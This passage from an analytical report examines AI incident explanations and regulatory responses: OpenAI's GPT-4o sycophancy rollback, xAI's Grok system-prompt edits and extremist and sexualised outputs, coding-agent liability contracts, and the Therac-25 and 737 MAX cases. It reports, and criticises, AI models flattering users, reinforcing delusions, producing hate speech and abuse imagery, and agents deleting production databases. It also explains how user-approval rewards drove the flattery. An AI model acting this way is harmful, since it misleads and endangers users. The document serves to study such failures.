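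Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce GPT‑4o's flattery quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", promised fixes, and said it would let users choose between several personalities because no single default could suit so many people. Offering this choice treats flattery partly as a matter of taste, but users who believe ChatGPT's praise are unlikely to look for a setting that stops it.

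Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and is much better. It explains how the company trains an update, and therefore how a set of apparent improvements could produce a sycophantic model.

OpenAI first trains an existing language model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the company scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, and liked by users. The model's behavior depends on the weight of each signal as much as on the choice of signals.

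The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an invented example, a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 3 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.0 to 5.8. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer wins by 7.0 to 5.5. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though nobody has changed the primary signal or decided that flattery is acceptable.

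OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and listed other changes that may have contributed, including one to the model's memory of past chats. The employees who spoke to the Times said more bluntly that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, and that users liked being flattered.

### Why the tests looked good

Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Both generally looked good. But the A/B test relied on thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns, and the update had trained the model on thumbs-up ratings. This makes the A/B result less reassuring, because a model that has learned to please users will do well on a test that measures their approval.

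The tests that could stop a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, a focus that left out flattery of ordinary users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it was researching related problems and its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had already developed such a test in 2022.

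Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off". The company released it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later admitted that this was the wrong call.

OpenAI and its employees gave somewhat different accounts of whether anyone had raised concerns about sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But according to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found this version too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team set up a discussion channel about its sycophancy. Four employees also said that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily, a measure the product team cared about a great deal. The discussion may have taken place outside the formal testing, in which case both accounts could be true. If the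 employees are right, the missing test was a smaller problem than a decision-making process that put usage figures ahead of a specific warning, because a company can add a test in a few weeks.

OpenAI's promises partly addressed this. It said that behaviour problems such as deception or a bad personality would now be grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B test results were good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It would also add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The commercial pressure was still there six months later, in October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that aimed to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

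### A training failure in release vocabulary

OpenAI's posts repeatedly use software-release terms such as "update", "rollout", "rollback" and "launch-blocking", but never the word "bug". Willison wrote of a "bug in ChatGPT's personality" after the first post, and praised the second as reminiscent of a good outage postmortem (Willison, 2025).

The vocabulary fits how OpenAI delivers a model, because the company can replace one version with another across all its servers, but it fits the cause much less well. There was no faulty line of code to correct. As far as anyone has said, the training process worked as its engineers had built it and produced more of what they were rewarding. Returning ordinary software to the version before a bug appeared removes the bug, but returning to an earlier model helps only if that model lacked the same tendency, and the one OpenAI restored already had it.

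The Times identifies the restored version as one from late March, which OpenAI called GG internally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished in February 2026 also says that the restored model remained sycophantic. OpenAI had described it as more balanced, and it probably was more balanced than the version it replaced.

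OpenAI deserves credit for how much it disclosed in its GPT-4o postmortem. It explained its training process, named a likely cause, and admitted that it had overruled its own testers. Microsoft's posts about Bing contain nothing comparable, and Amazon did not publish its internal report on the Kiro outage.

OpenAI's account also made the failure look shorter than it was. In its second post, published within nine days of the first release, OpenAI dated the start of the episode to 24 April and its end to about five days later, and listed the lessons it had learned. Readers could reasonably conclude that ChatGPT had been too flattering only for those few days. OpenAI explained why one version was worse than its predecessor but did not examine whether the predecessor was safe.

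Journalists were already reporting a more serious problem, that ChatGPT had reinforced some people's delusions. Rolling Stone described such cases in early May, and Kashmir Hill wrote about similar ones in the Times in June. Hill's article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which in late July reviewed the April update and compared OpenAI's statements with its actions.

### What became of GPT-4o

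In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems. Its main weakness was missing harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Two and a half years earlier, Microsoft had blamed long chats for Bing's behaviour. The mechanisms may be quite different, but long conversations were still hard to make safe.

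OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry from people who were attached to it. Altman said in October that some users loved the model and that it was causing some users harm they didn't want. When OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, it cited improvements in newer models and said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement doesn't mention sycophancy. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had also justified it in internal meetings by saying the company found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

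GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy on the day it left ChatGPT, according to Silberling (2026), *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites similar results from Spiral-Bench, a test of this sort of behaviour. Both are brief second-hand reports, but they agree with what OpenAI's officials were apparently saying in private. The rollback removed one bad update, but dealing with the rest of the problem took a different model. Even then, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to outside developers, as its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains.

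### The postmortem as evidence

On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. According to Tech Justice Law Project (2025), one of the two groups, the suits mainly concern the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024, not the April 2025 update. The plaintiffs say OpenAI rushed that release without proper testing. TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis* quotes a sentence that recurs in the filings: "This tragedy was not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case". The plaintiffs reject the bug explanation and attribute the harm to deliberate design.

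A later complaint from the same groups, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, was filed in 2026. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, says that GPT-4o spent weeks affirming his belief that he was Jesus Christ before he attempted suicide. The complaint twice quotes OpenAI's first post as an admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". But the post was about the update of 25 April, and Lines attempted suicide on 28 March, four weeks earlier. Either his lawyers are stretching the quotation, or earlier versions had the same fault to a lesser degree, as the reporting on the rollback suggests.

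These are allegations, and the complaint miscalculates the number of users showing signs of psychosis or mania as 800,000, when 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000. In February 2026, a San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI (the Journal reports 13), according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April, a federal judge declined to pause a related case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). None of this counts as an official reaction in the sense used here, since private citizens brought the suits.

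On 9 December 2025, 42 state Attorneys General (2025) wrote to thirteen companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (signatory count from Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). Much of the letter concerns children, but it also lists deaths and psychiatric hospitalisations among adults. Its definition of sycophancy borrows a phrase about validating doubts and fuelling anger almost word for word from OpenAI's second post. The letter also cites that post when it explains how thumbs-up data can make a model sycophantic and when it states that developers "admit" the behaviour raises safety concerns.

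The attorneys general asked for some things OpenAI had already promised, such as testing for sycophancy before release. They also wanted companies to publish the results, keep public logs of incidents and repairs, separate safety decisions from revenue decisions, and recall a product if they couldn't stop dangerous output. They gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit. They warned that companies may be breaking state law, but their letter doesn't compel anything by itself. It is at about the second step on the ladder of official reactions, a formal demand for information and commitments.

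No regulator appears to have acted on the rollback itself. Neither the Times investigation nor the Journal article mentions an inquiry into it, and the attorneys general refer to no earlier one, though all three could have missed a quiet inquiry. The postmortem probably doesn't explain the seven months between the rollback and the attorneys general's letter. In early May 2025 the update was known largely for things like praising silly business ideas, which gave an attorney general little to pursue. Reports of delusions had begun to appear, but the lawsuits over ChatGPT came later, with a wrongful-death suit in August and seven more suits in November. Officials wrote their letter once there were deaths to list in it, and they used OpenAI's explanation as one of their sources.

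## Company explanations: xAI and Grok's extremist output

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. People can talk to Grok privately, or tag its account, @grok, in a post on X and get a public reply. A bad public reply can break laws about what people and platforms may publish, which deleting a database rarely does. Between February 2025 and January 2026, xAI and X attributed Grok's failures to employees, a piece of code and users, which are three of the four usual explanations.

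### February 2025: an employee who hadn't absorbed the culture

Less than a week after Grok 3's release, users asked it, "Who is the biggest misinformation spreader?" They had turned on a setting that shows its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The reasoning mentioned an instruction not to name Musk or Donald Trump. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) describes reproducing the behaviour once, but by the morning of Sunday 23 February Grok was naming Trump again.

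Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that someone had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. According to eWeek, he blamed "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help. Babuschkin said the employee hadn't asked anyone for confirmation and that code reviewers had missed the change. He also said that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk had no part in it.

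In those replies, Babuschkin pointed to xAI's policy of letting users see Grok's system prompt, which helps people find a bad edit after it has gone live. He did not announce a new control. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, who asked whether people could change the prompt without review. Either xAI had no effective review of prompt changes or its reviewers had let this one through, and reversing the edit did not fix either problem.

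### May 2025: an unauthorised edit

On Wednesday 14 May, @grok spent several hours replying to unrelated posts with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said this happened because an "unauthorised modification" of the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI did not name the person or explain how they did it.

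This time xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a history of changes. It also promised checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Soon afterwards Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible. If it wasn't, reversing the edit would not have fixed this second problem.

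### July 2025: a faulty code path

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. Four days later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic memes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted some of the posts and took the bot offline.

xAI gave its full explanation on Saturday 12 July, with an apology for "horrific behavior". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes much of it. xAI said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which prepares the model's input, had added a set of outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said it had removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*,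 the company called the incident isolated and said the underlying language model had not caused it.

The controls from May should have helped, but they did little. xAI could argue that the new review process was never involved, since a check on prompt edits might not cover an update to surrounding code. That argument doesn't apply to monitoring. The company noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, hours after the update, and the bot kept running until the afternoon. Publishing the prompts didn't help either, because the text that xAI blamed was not in them.

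xAI had also promised in July to block hate speech before Grok posted it. In November 2025 a European Commission spokesperson called new output from Grok "appalling", as Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025) reports. Either the filter missed that output or xAI had not built one that worked.

### How a few lines can change a chatbot

A language model receives its standing instructions in the same text as the rest of its input. When someone tags @grok, the software around the model combines the system prompt, the posts on X and the user's question into one long text, which the model continues. Every part of that text affects which words are likely to come next. An engineer who adds a sentence to the system prompt adds it to every conversation without changing the model itself.

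In February 2025, an instruction led Grok to leave out sources critical of two men. In May, another gave Grok a conclusion, which it inserted into unrelated replies. By xAI's account, the July instructions led Grok to copy the tone and context of the posts it was answering. One of them described Grok as speaking bluntly and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". With that line in the prompt, a user who tagged Grok under an extremist post also gave it a style to imitate.

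However, a prompt can only bring out what a model has already learned to produce. Willison first guessed that two lines in the published prompt had caused the July posts, then added an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt at all. Bicking argued that a small change to the prompt couldn't push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI must have been looser about safety in general. He didn't test this, although it would be fairly simple to give several models the same instructions and posts and compare their replies.

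Musk seems to have agreed with Bicking about the model. On the day xAI said the model wasn't the cause, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post. Musk's account and xAI's are compatible only if the code triggered the output and the model was unusually easy to trigger. In that case, removing the code was a real repair but left most of the problem in the model.

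A smaller failure the same month shows how awkward it can be to fix a model through its prompt. Grok 4, a newer model, has no surname. When users asked for one, it searched the internet, found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", and gave that as its name. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity and to avoid searching in such cases. The company later added "even when asked", which suggests that the first wording hadn't been enough.

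### What the published prompts let outsiders check

Before May, outsiders mostly had to ask Grok what its instructions were. During the South Africa episode, Grok wrote that its prompt required it to accept "white genocide" as real, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that models often make things up and that Grok is not a reliable source. Once xAI published the prompt, people could read the wording, see when xAI had changed it and compare the change with Grok's behaviour.

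xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies to publish their system prompts, according to a copy of The Verge's article *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. In July, xAI's published prompts included new lines telling Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, "as long as they are well substantiated".

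But the published file was a copy that xAI updated by hand, and nobody outside the company could confirm that it matched the prompt in use. After xAI blamed the sentence about offending people, Willison found that it didn't appear in the file's earlier history. He suggested that the public file should update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. Automatic updates still would not have shown who made an edit, what the upstream code did or how xAI had trained the model. So the public could check the wording of the new prompt, which was the less important half of the July explanation, but had to trust xAI about the rest.

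### Accurate, careless or deliberate

xAI's explanations for February and May were probably accurate as far as they went. Users had seen signs of the February instruction before the company confirmed it, and Grok returned to normal once xAI removed it. A chatbot that suddenly raises one political topic in every conversation, and stops within hours, has almost certainly received an instruction to do so.

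xAI's July explanation blamed a faulty update that went live late on Monday 7 July. But Stieffatre's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* reports that Grok was already spreading a conspiracy theory about Jews controlling the media the weekend before. If that is right, the update can't have caused the first antisemitic posts, though it may have made things much worse. xAI added its new "politically incorrect" lines that same weekend, which fits the timing better.

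Weak management explains the sequence even if no one at xAI intended it. One employee could change what Grok told everybody, a second edit got past review three months later, and by July the company's public record of its prompts was incomplete. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She compares that with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year.

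Some people suspected a deliberate choice. In one reply collected by VentureBeat, a commenter said that staff obviously couldn't change the prompt without review and that Babuschkin was doing "damage control". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that people had been asking since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with its answers for political reasons. Nobody has produced evidence that Musk ordered the February or May edits, and bias in his favour isn't enough to prove it. In July, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on Israel and Palestine. xAI said that the model could identify which company had built it and was trying to align itself with that company. If so, Grok could favour Musk without anyone having written an instruction to do so.

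The argument that xAI made a deliberate choice is stronger for July, though the choice was about Grok's character and not about Hitler. xAI wrote the "politically incorrect" lines on purpose, and Musk advertised the result. In his 12 July post he complained that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a chatbot he considered too woke and "mechahitler", so he was evidently adjusting its politics by hand. xAI surely didn't want Grok's output on 8 July, but it had chosen to make Grok more willing to offend. Its official explanation, an accident in old code, omits that choice.

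### Turkey, Poland and the European Commission

Officials in Turkey and Poland acted before xAI had given its full explanation. On 9 July a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts, about 50 according to a legal scholar cited in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). The posts had allegedly insulted President Erdogan, the founder of the republic and religious values, and existing Turkish law forbids all three kinds of insult. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that prosecutors also opened an investigation. A court later ordered a block on Grok's whole X account, citing national security and public order, but X had not enforced the order when Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* appeared.

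Grok had also insulted Polish politicians and the late Pope John Paul II, in Polish. Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's minister for digital affairs, warned that Poland could ban X, according to PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*. In a letter on 9 July he asked the European Commission to investigate under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. He argued that the harm had arisen not "by accident, but by design", and cited the instruction about political incorrectness. He could use that instruction as evidence against xAI's latest explanation because of the transparency the company had promised as a remedy in May.

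The Commission said on 10 July that it was in touch with X. Kolodny reports in *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts* that it called in xAI's representatives for a technical meeting on Monday 14 July, two days after the apology. On 19 September it sent X a formal request for information that included questions about the antisemitic posts, according to a Commission press release reprinted by IT-Online. The faulty code had been gone for two months by then, so the Commission clearly didn't think the repair settled the matter.

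*Twitter AI’s Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* (Swindle, 2025) reports that the US military signed a deal with xAI at about the time of the Brussels meeting. American officials had access to the same explanation as officials in Turkey and the EU, but they reacted differently to the same event. Turkey had laws against insult and the EU had a law on platform risks. Their politics also differed, since Turkey routinely blocks websites and Musk already had poor relations with Brussels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of law. It does show that xAI's explanation alone didn't determine how governments reacted.

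No regulator appears to have acted on the February or May episodes. Shielding Musk from criticism broke no obvious law, so officials had little to act on in February. The May replies were public and inflammatory enough that a European regulator could have asked about them. The company's quick explanation may have helped prevent that, but the replies also stopped within hours, which would explain the lack of questions equally well.

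Even in July the Commission went no further than an inquiry. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, but for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and withholding data from researchers. That case had taken two years. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's attempt to have the fine annulled. Slow procedure and US pressure explain the lack of a penalty for the antisemitic posts at least as plausibly as xAI's apology does.

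### Sexualised images, winter 2025–26

In late December 2025, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images AI Forensics analysed contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Some of the people shown were children. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

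X initially held users responsible. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a warning from X's safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. This was fairer than blaming someone for a misconfigured token, because these users intended the result, but the warning doesn't explain why Grok complied. Musk called the criticism an "excuse for censorship".

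Officials weren't persuaded. The Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok. When X then restricted image generation to paying subscribers, a Commission spokesperson said this did not end the problem, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission president criticises X over spread of deepfakes*. Malaysia blocked Grok. In Britain, the online safety regulator Ofcom asked X to explain how such images could circulate. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026 because X's first answer didn't satisfy it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.

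The Commission opened its own formal investigation on 26 January and is examining whether X properly assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform. X's case seems weak. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She concludes that Grok's safeguards "were not missing by accident" and that the company had removed them, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Gawkowski had said something similar about the antisemitic posts.

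On 3 December 2026, the investigation was still undecided after more than ten months. That week, an EU ban took effect on "nudification" tools, which make clothed people appear naked. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had yet to enforce the ones it had. The failure she points to differs from the one the claim describes, because the law already existed and officials had rejected the company's excuses.

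Ofcom's case was also still open when it published an update on 14 October 2026, but the regulator had narrowed it (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). While gathering evidence, Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without passing an age check. X fixed this immediately, so Ofcom set aside its assessment of X's duties to protect children from harmful content. This is the closest thing in Grok's record to a fix that held off enforcement, but Ofcom had found the fault itself and said it was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom made no finding on the child protection duties and may return to them. It is still investigating whether X protected people from illegal images.

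## Contracts, liability law and the habit of patching software

Officials could act against Grok because laws on illegal content already existed. A business that loses its database to an agent must rely mostly on its contract with the vendor, and software companies have spent decades writing contracts that leave them owing very little when a product fails.

### "As is"

Most software is licensed "as is", meaning the vendor doesn't promise it will work. American law has long allowed this. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every US state has adopted and that courts have often applied to software, the words "as is" are usually enough to remove the promises a sale would otherwise imply. A seller can also exclude consequential damages, or knock-on losses such as missed sales. Under the Code, such an exclusion is presumed unfair when a consumer product injures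 someone, but not when the loss is commercial.

In 1993 the construction firm M.A. Mortenson prepared a bid with a program from Timberline Software, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a newer version to some other customers. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), Washington's Supreme Court still enforced the licence, which limited Mortenson's recovery to the price of the program.

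Suing for negligence instead is also difficult. Courts in the United States, Britain and Canada are reluctant to make careless people pay for purely economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors cut a power cable, which stopped work at a steel factory. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit on it, but nothing for the four more batches it couldn't melt while the power was off. Judges worry that otherwise one mistake could make somebody liable to everyone who does business with the victim. The loss from a deleted database is hard to classify, because courts have disagreed about whether data is property, and much of the cost is staff time and missed business.

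The internet then made software repairs cheap. Microsoft put its security updates on a monthly schedule in October 2003, and patching flaws came to look like routine maintenance. Patching is a sensible way to handle security flaws, since nobody finds them all before release and a quick patch protects people. Companies also have a legal incentive to make repairs, because Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective. Plaintiffs may still quote what a company writes about the cause of a flaw, as Lines's lawyers did with OpenAI's post on sycophancy.

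### What a customer could recover for a deleted database

Makers of coding agents have kept these terms and added some about AI. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for Cursor, anyone who turns on the mode that runs code without review is "assuming all risks associated with the execution of automatically generated code", including data loss. Schneider (2025) reports in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that in June 2025 the company added a description of AI models' typical errors and a statement that users bear all the risks of relying on its suggestions.

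Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), which covers the coding agent Devin, makes customers responsible for backups and accepts "no obligation or liability" for the loss of their data. It also counts an agent's actions as "output", which customers must evaluate before they use it. Customers can do this with a suggested line of code, but not with a deletion that the agent has already carried out.

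Replit (2026) offers slightly more protection in its commercial agreement. It provides the platform "as is" but also promises that the platform will perform materially as documented. Since the documentation now describes the separate databases, a business whose agent still reached live data during development might have a claim.

Suppose a small company has paid $200 a month for an AI agent for a year when the agent deletes the company's production database. Rebuilding the records costs $50,000, and the company loses another $30,000 in sales.

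| Vendor | Most the company could normally recover | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Anysphere | $1,200 (six months' fees, or $100 if that is more) | It accepted the risk if it turned on automatic execution |
| Cognition | Nothing for the data; $2,400 for other claims | Only gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct clearly lifts these limits |
| Replit | $2,400 (twelve months' fees) | It must prove a breach, and can't claim lost profits |

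Large customers can negotiate better terms, and some laws override such clauses. But a typical small firm could win at most a small fraction of its $80,000 loss, probably less than a lawyer would charge. Under Replit's 2026 terms, a court could have awarded Lemkin at most what he had paid Replit over the previous year, so a full refund would have given him as much as winning in court. Replit's business customers also agree to defend the company against claims that their use of the platform harmed others. If a firm like PocketOS had built its product on Replit, and the car-rental companies had sued Replit over their lost bookings, the firm might have had to pay for Replit's defence.

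These contracts suggest another reason why officials heard so little about deleted databases. When a vendor blames a deletion on user error, the customer has often already accepted that risk in the contract. Few customers have enough at stake to sue, and those who try may not get a public hearing. Cognition's agreement requires private arbitration of disputes, makes the negotiations beforehand confidential, and forbids customers to publish performance information about the product. These obstacles would discourage lawsuits even if no company had ever promised a fix.

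### Therac-25: six overdoses

The state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited built the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) used lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct how the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of them died as a result.

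The Therac-25's X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about a hundred times stronger than its electron treatment did. A turntable had to rotate a metal target and a filter into the beam's path, and without them the patient could receive an enormous dose. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL relied more on software in the Therac-25, and left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis.

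The first patient, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" during treatment. Her hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with a typical dose of about 200. He asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread its beam, and its engineers told him it could not.

Seven weeks later a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads while the display read "no dose". AECL couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected one of the switches that reported the turntable's position. It changed how the machine read the switches and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL conceded that it could not be sure of the cause.

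Hospitals believed AECL's figure for how much safer it had made the Therac-25, its radiation therapy machine. When a woman treated in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the pattern. AECL wrote that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff hadn't suspected the machine because AECL had just made it so much safer.

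In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, corrected it to "e" for electron and turned on the beam. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54". Such pauses were common and had always been harmless, so she pressed the key to proceed. The first shot had already hit the patient, and the second hit him as he was getting up to find help. He died five months later. According to the centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, the manufacturer, AECL, said it knew of no other overdoses. AECL suggested an electrical fault, but an engineering firm found none, and the centre put the machine back into service.

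Three weeks after the first Tyler accident, the same operator made the same correction and another man received a fatal dose. Hager and the operator then worked out how to produce the malfunction at will. It occurred when she finished typing the correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen then showed the new mode, but the machine kept some settings from the old one.

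As its first remedy, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and disable the switch underneath. The FDA found that the letter did not explain the defect or the danger. On 2 May 1986 it declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective action plan. The early versions of AECL's plan lacked a proper test plan and software documentation, and the FDA kept sending them back. AECL claimed that its changes improved safety by "many orders of magnitude".

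Hospitals were still using the machine in January 1987, when a second patient in Yakima received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. A different bug made the software skip its check of the turntable whenever a counter was at zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the operator happened to press a button at that moment.

In February the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, a restriction that lasted until August. An FDA official wrote in a memo that the agency couldn't possibly find every way the software might fail. The final plan fixed the known bugs, but also added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing, and an independent monitor of the turntable's position. The Therac-20 turned out to contain the Tyler bug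 as well, but its hardware had stopped the beam each time, so users had noticed only blown fuses.

Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each flaw as it was found did not make the Therac-25 safe, because "there will always be another bug". They advise assuming that software will sometimes do the wrong thing and protecting the patient with a safeguard that doesn't depend on it. Restricting an agent's permissions follows the same principle. Engineers have not always taken this advice. In her thirty-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, Leveson writes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

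AECL's explanations seem to have delayed regulators. After the Hamilton overdose, the FDA audited the switch repair and hospitals returned to normal procedures. Canada's regulator asked for more, including an end to the one-key restart after dose errors, but AECL only cut the number of restarts from five to three. Regulators and hospitals also lacked information. Leveson and Turner believe the FDA didn't hear about the Marietta case until after the Tyler accidents, and hospitals in Yakima and Tyler both understood from AECL that nobody else had had a problem. This made it harder to recognize the six overdoses as a pattern.

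### The 737 MAX, and where both comparisons fail

Boeing's 737 MAX is a clearer example of a regulator waiting for a promised fix. In October 2018 one crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the problem, and Boeing began work on a software update. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019, before the update was finished, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and in the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months. The prospect of a patch had helped delay the grounding by four and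 a half months.

These comparisons have two limits. People died, so nobody could dismiss the failures as a commercial dispute between a vendor and its customer. The FDA and the FAA also already had authority over these products, and could reject a repair or take a machine out of use. No agency has to approve Replit's separate databases or Railway's delay on deletions. The two cases are good evidence that a promised repair can persuade an existing regulator to wait, but weak evidence on whether it can stop legislators from creating a regulator.

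### Changes to the inherited rules

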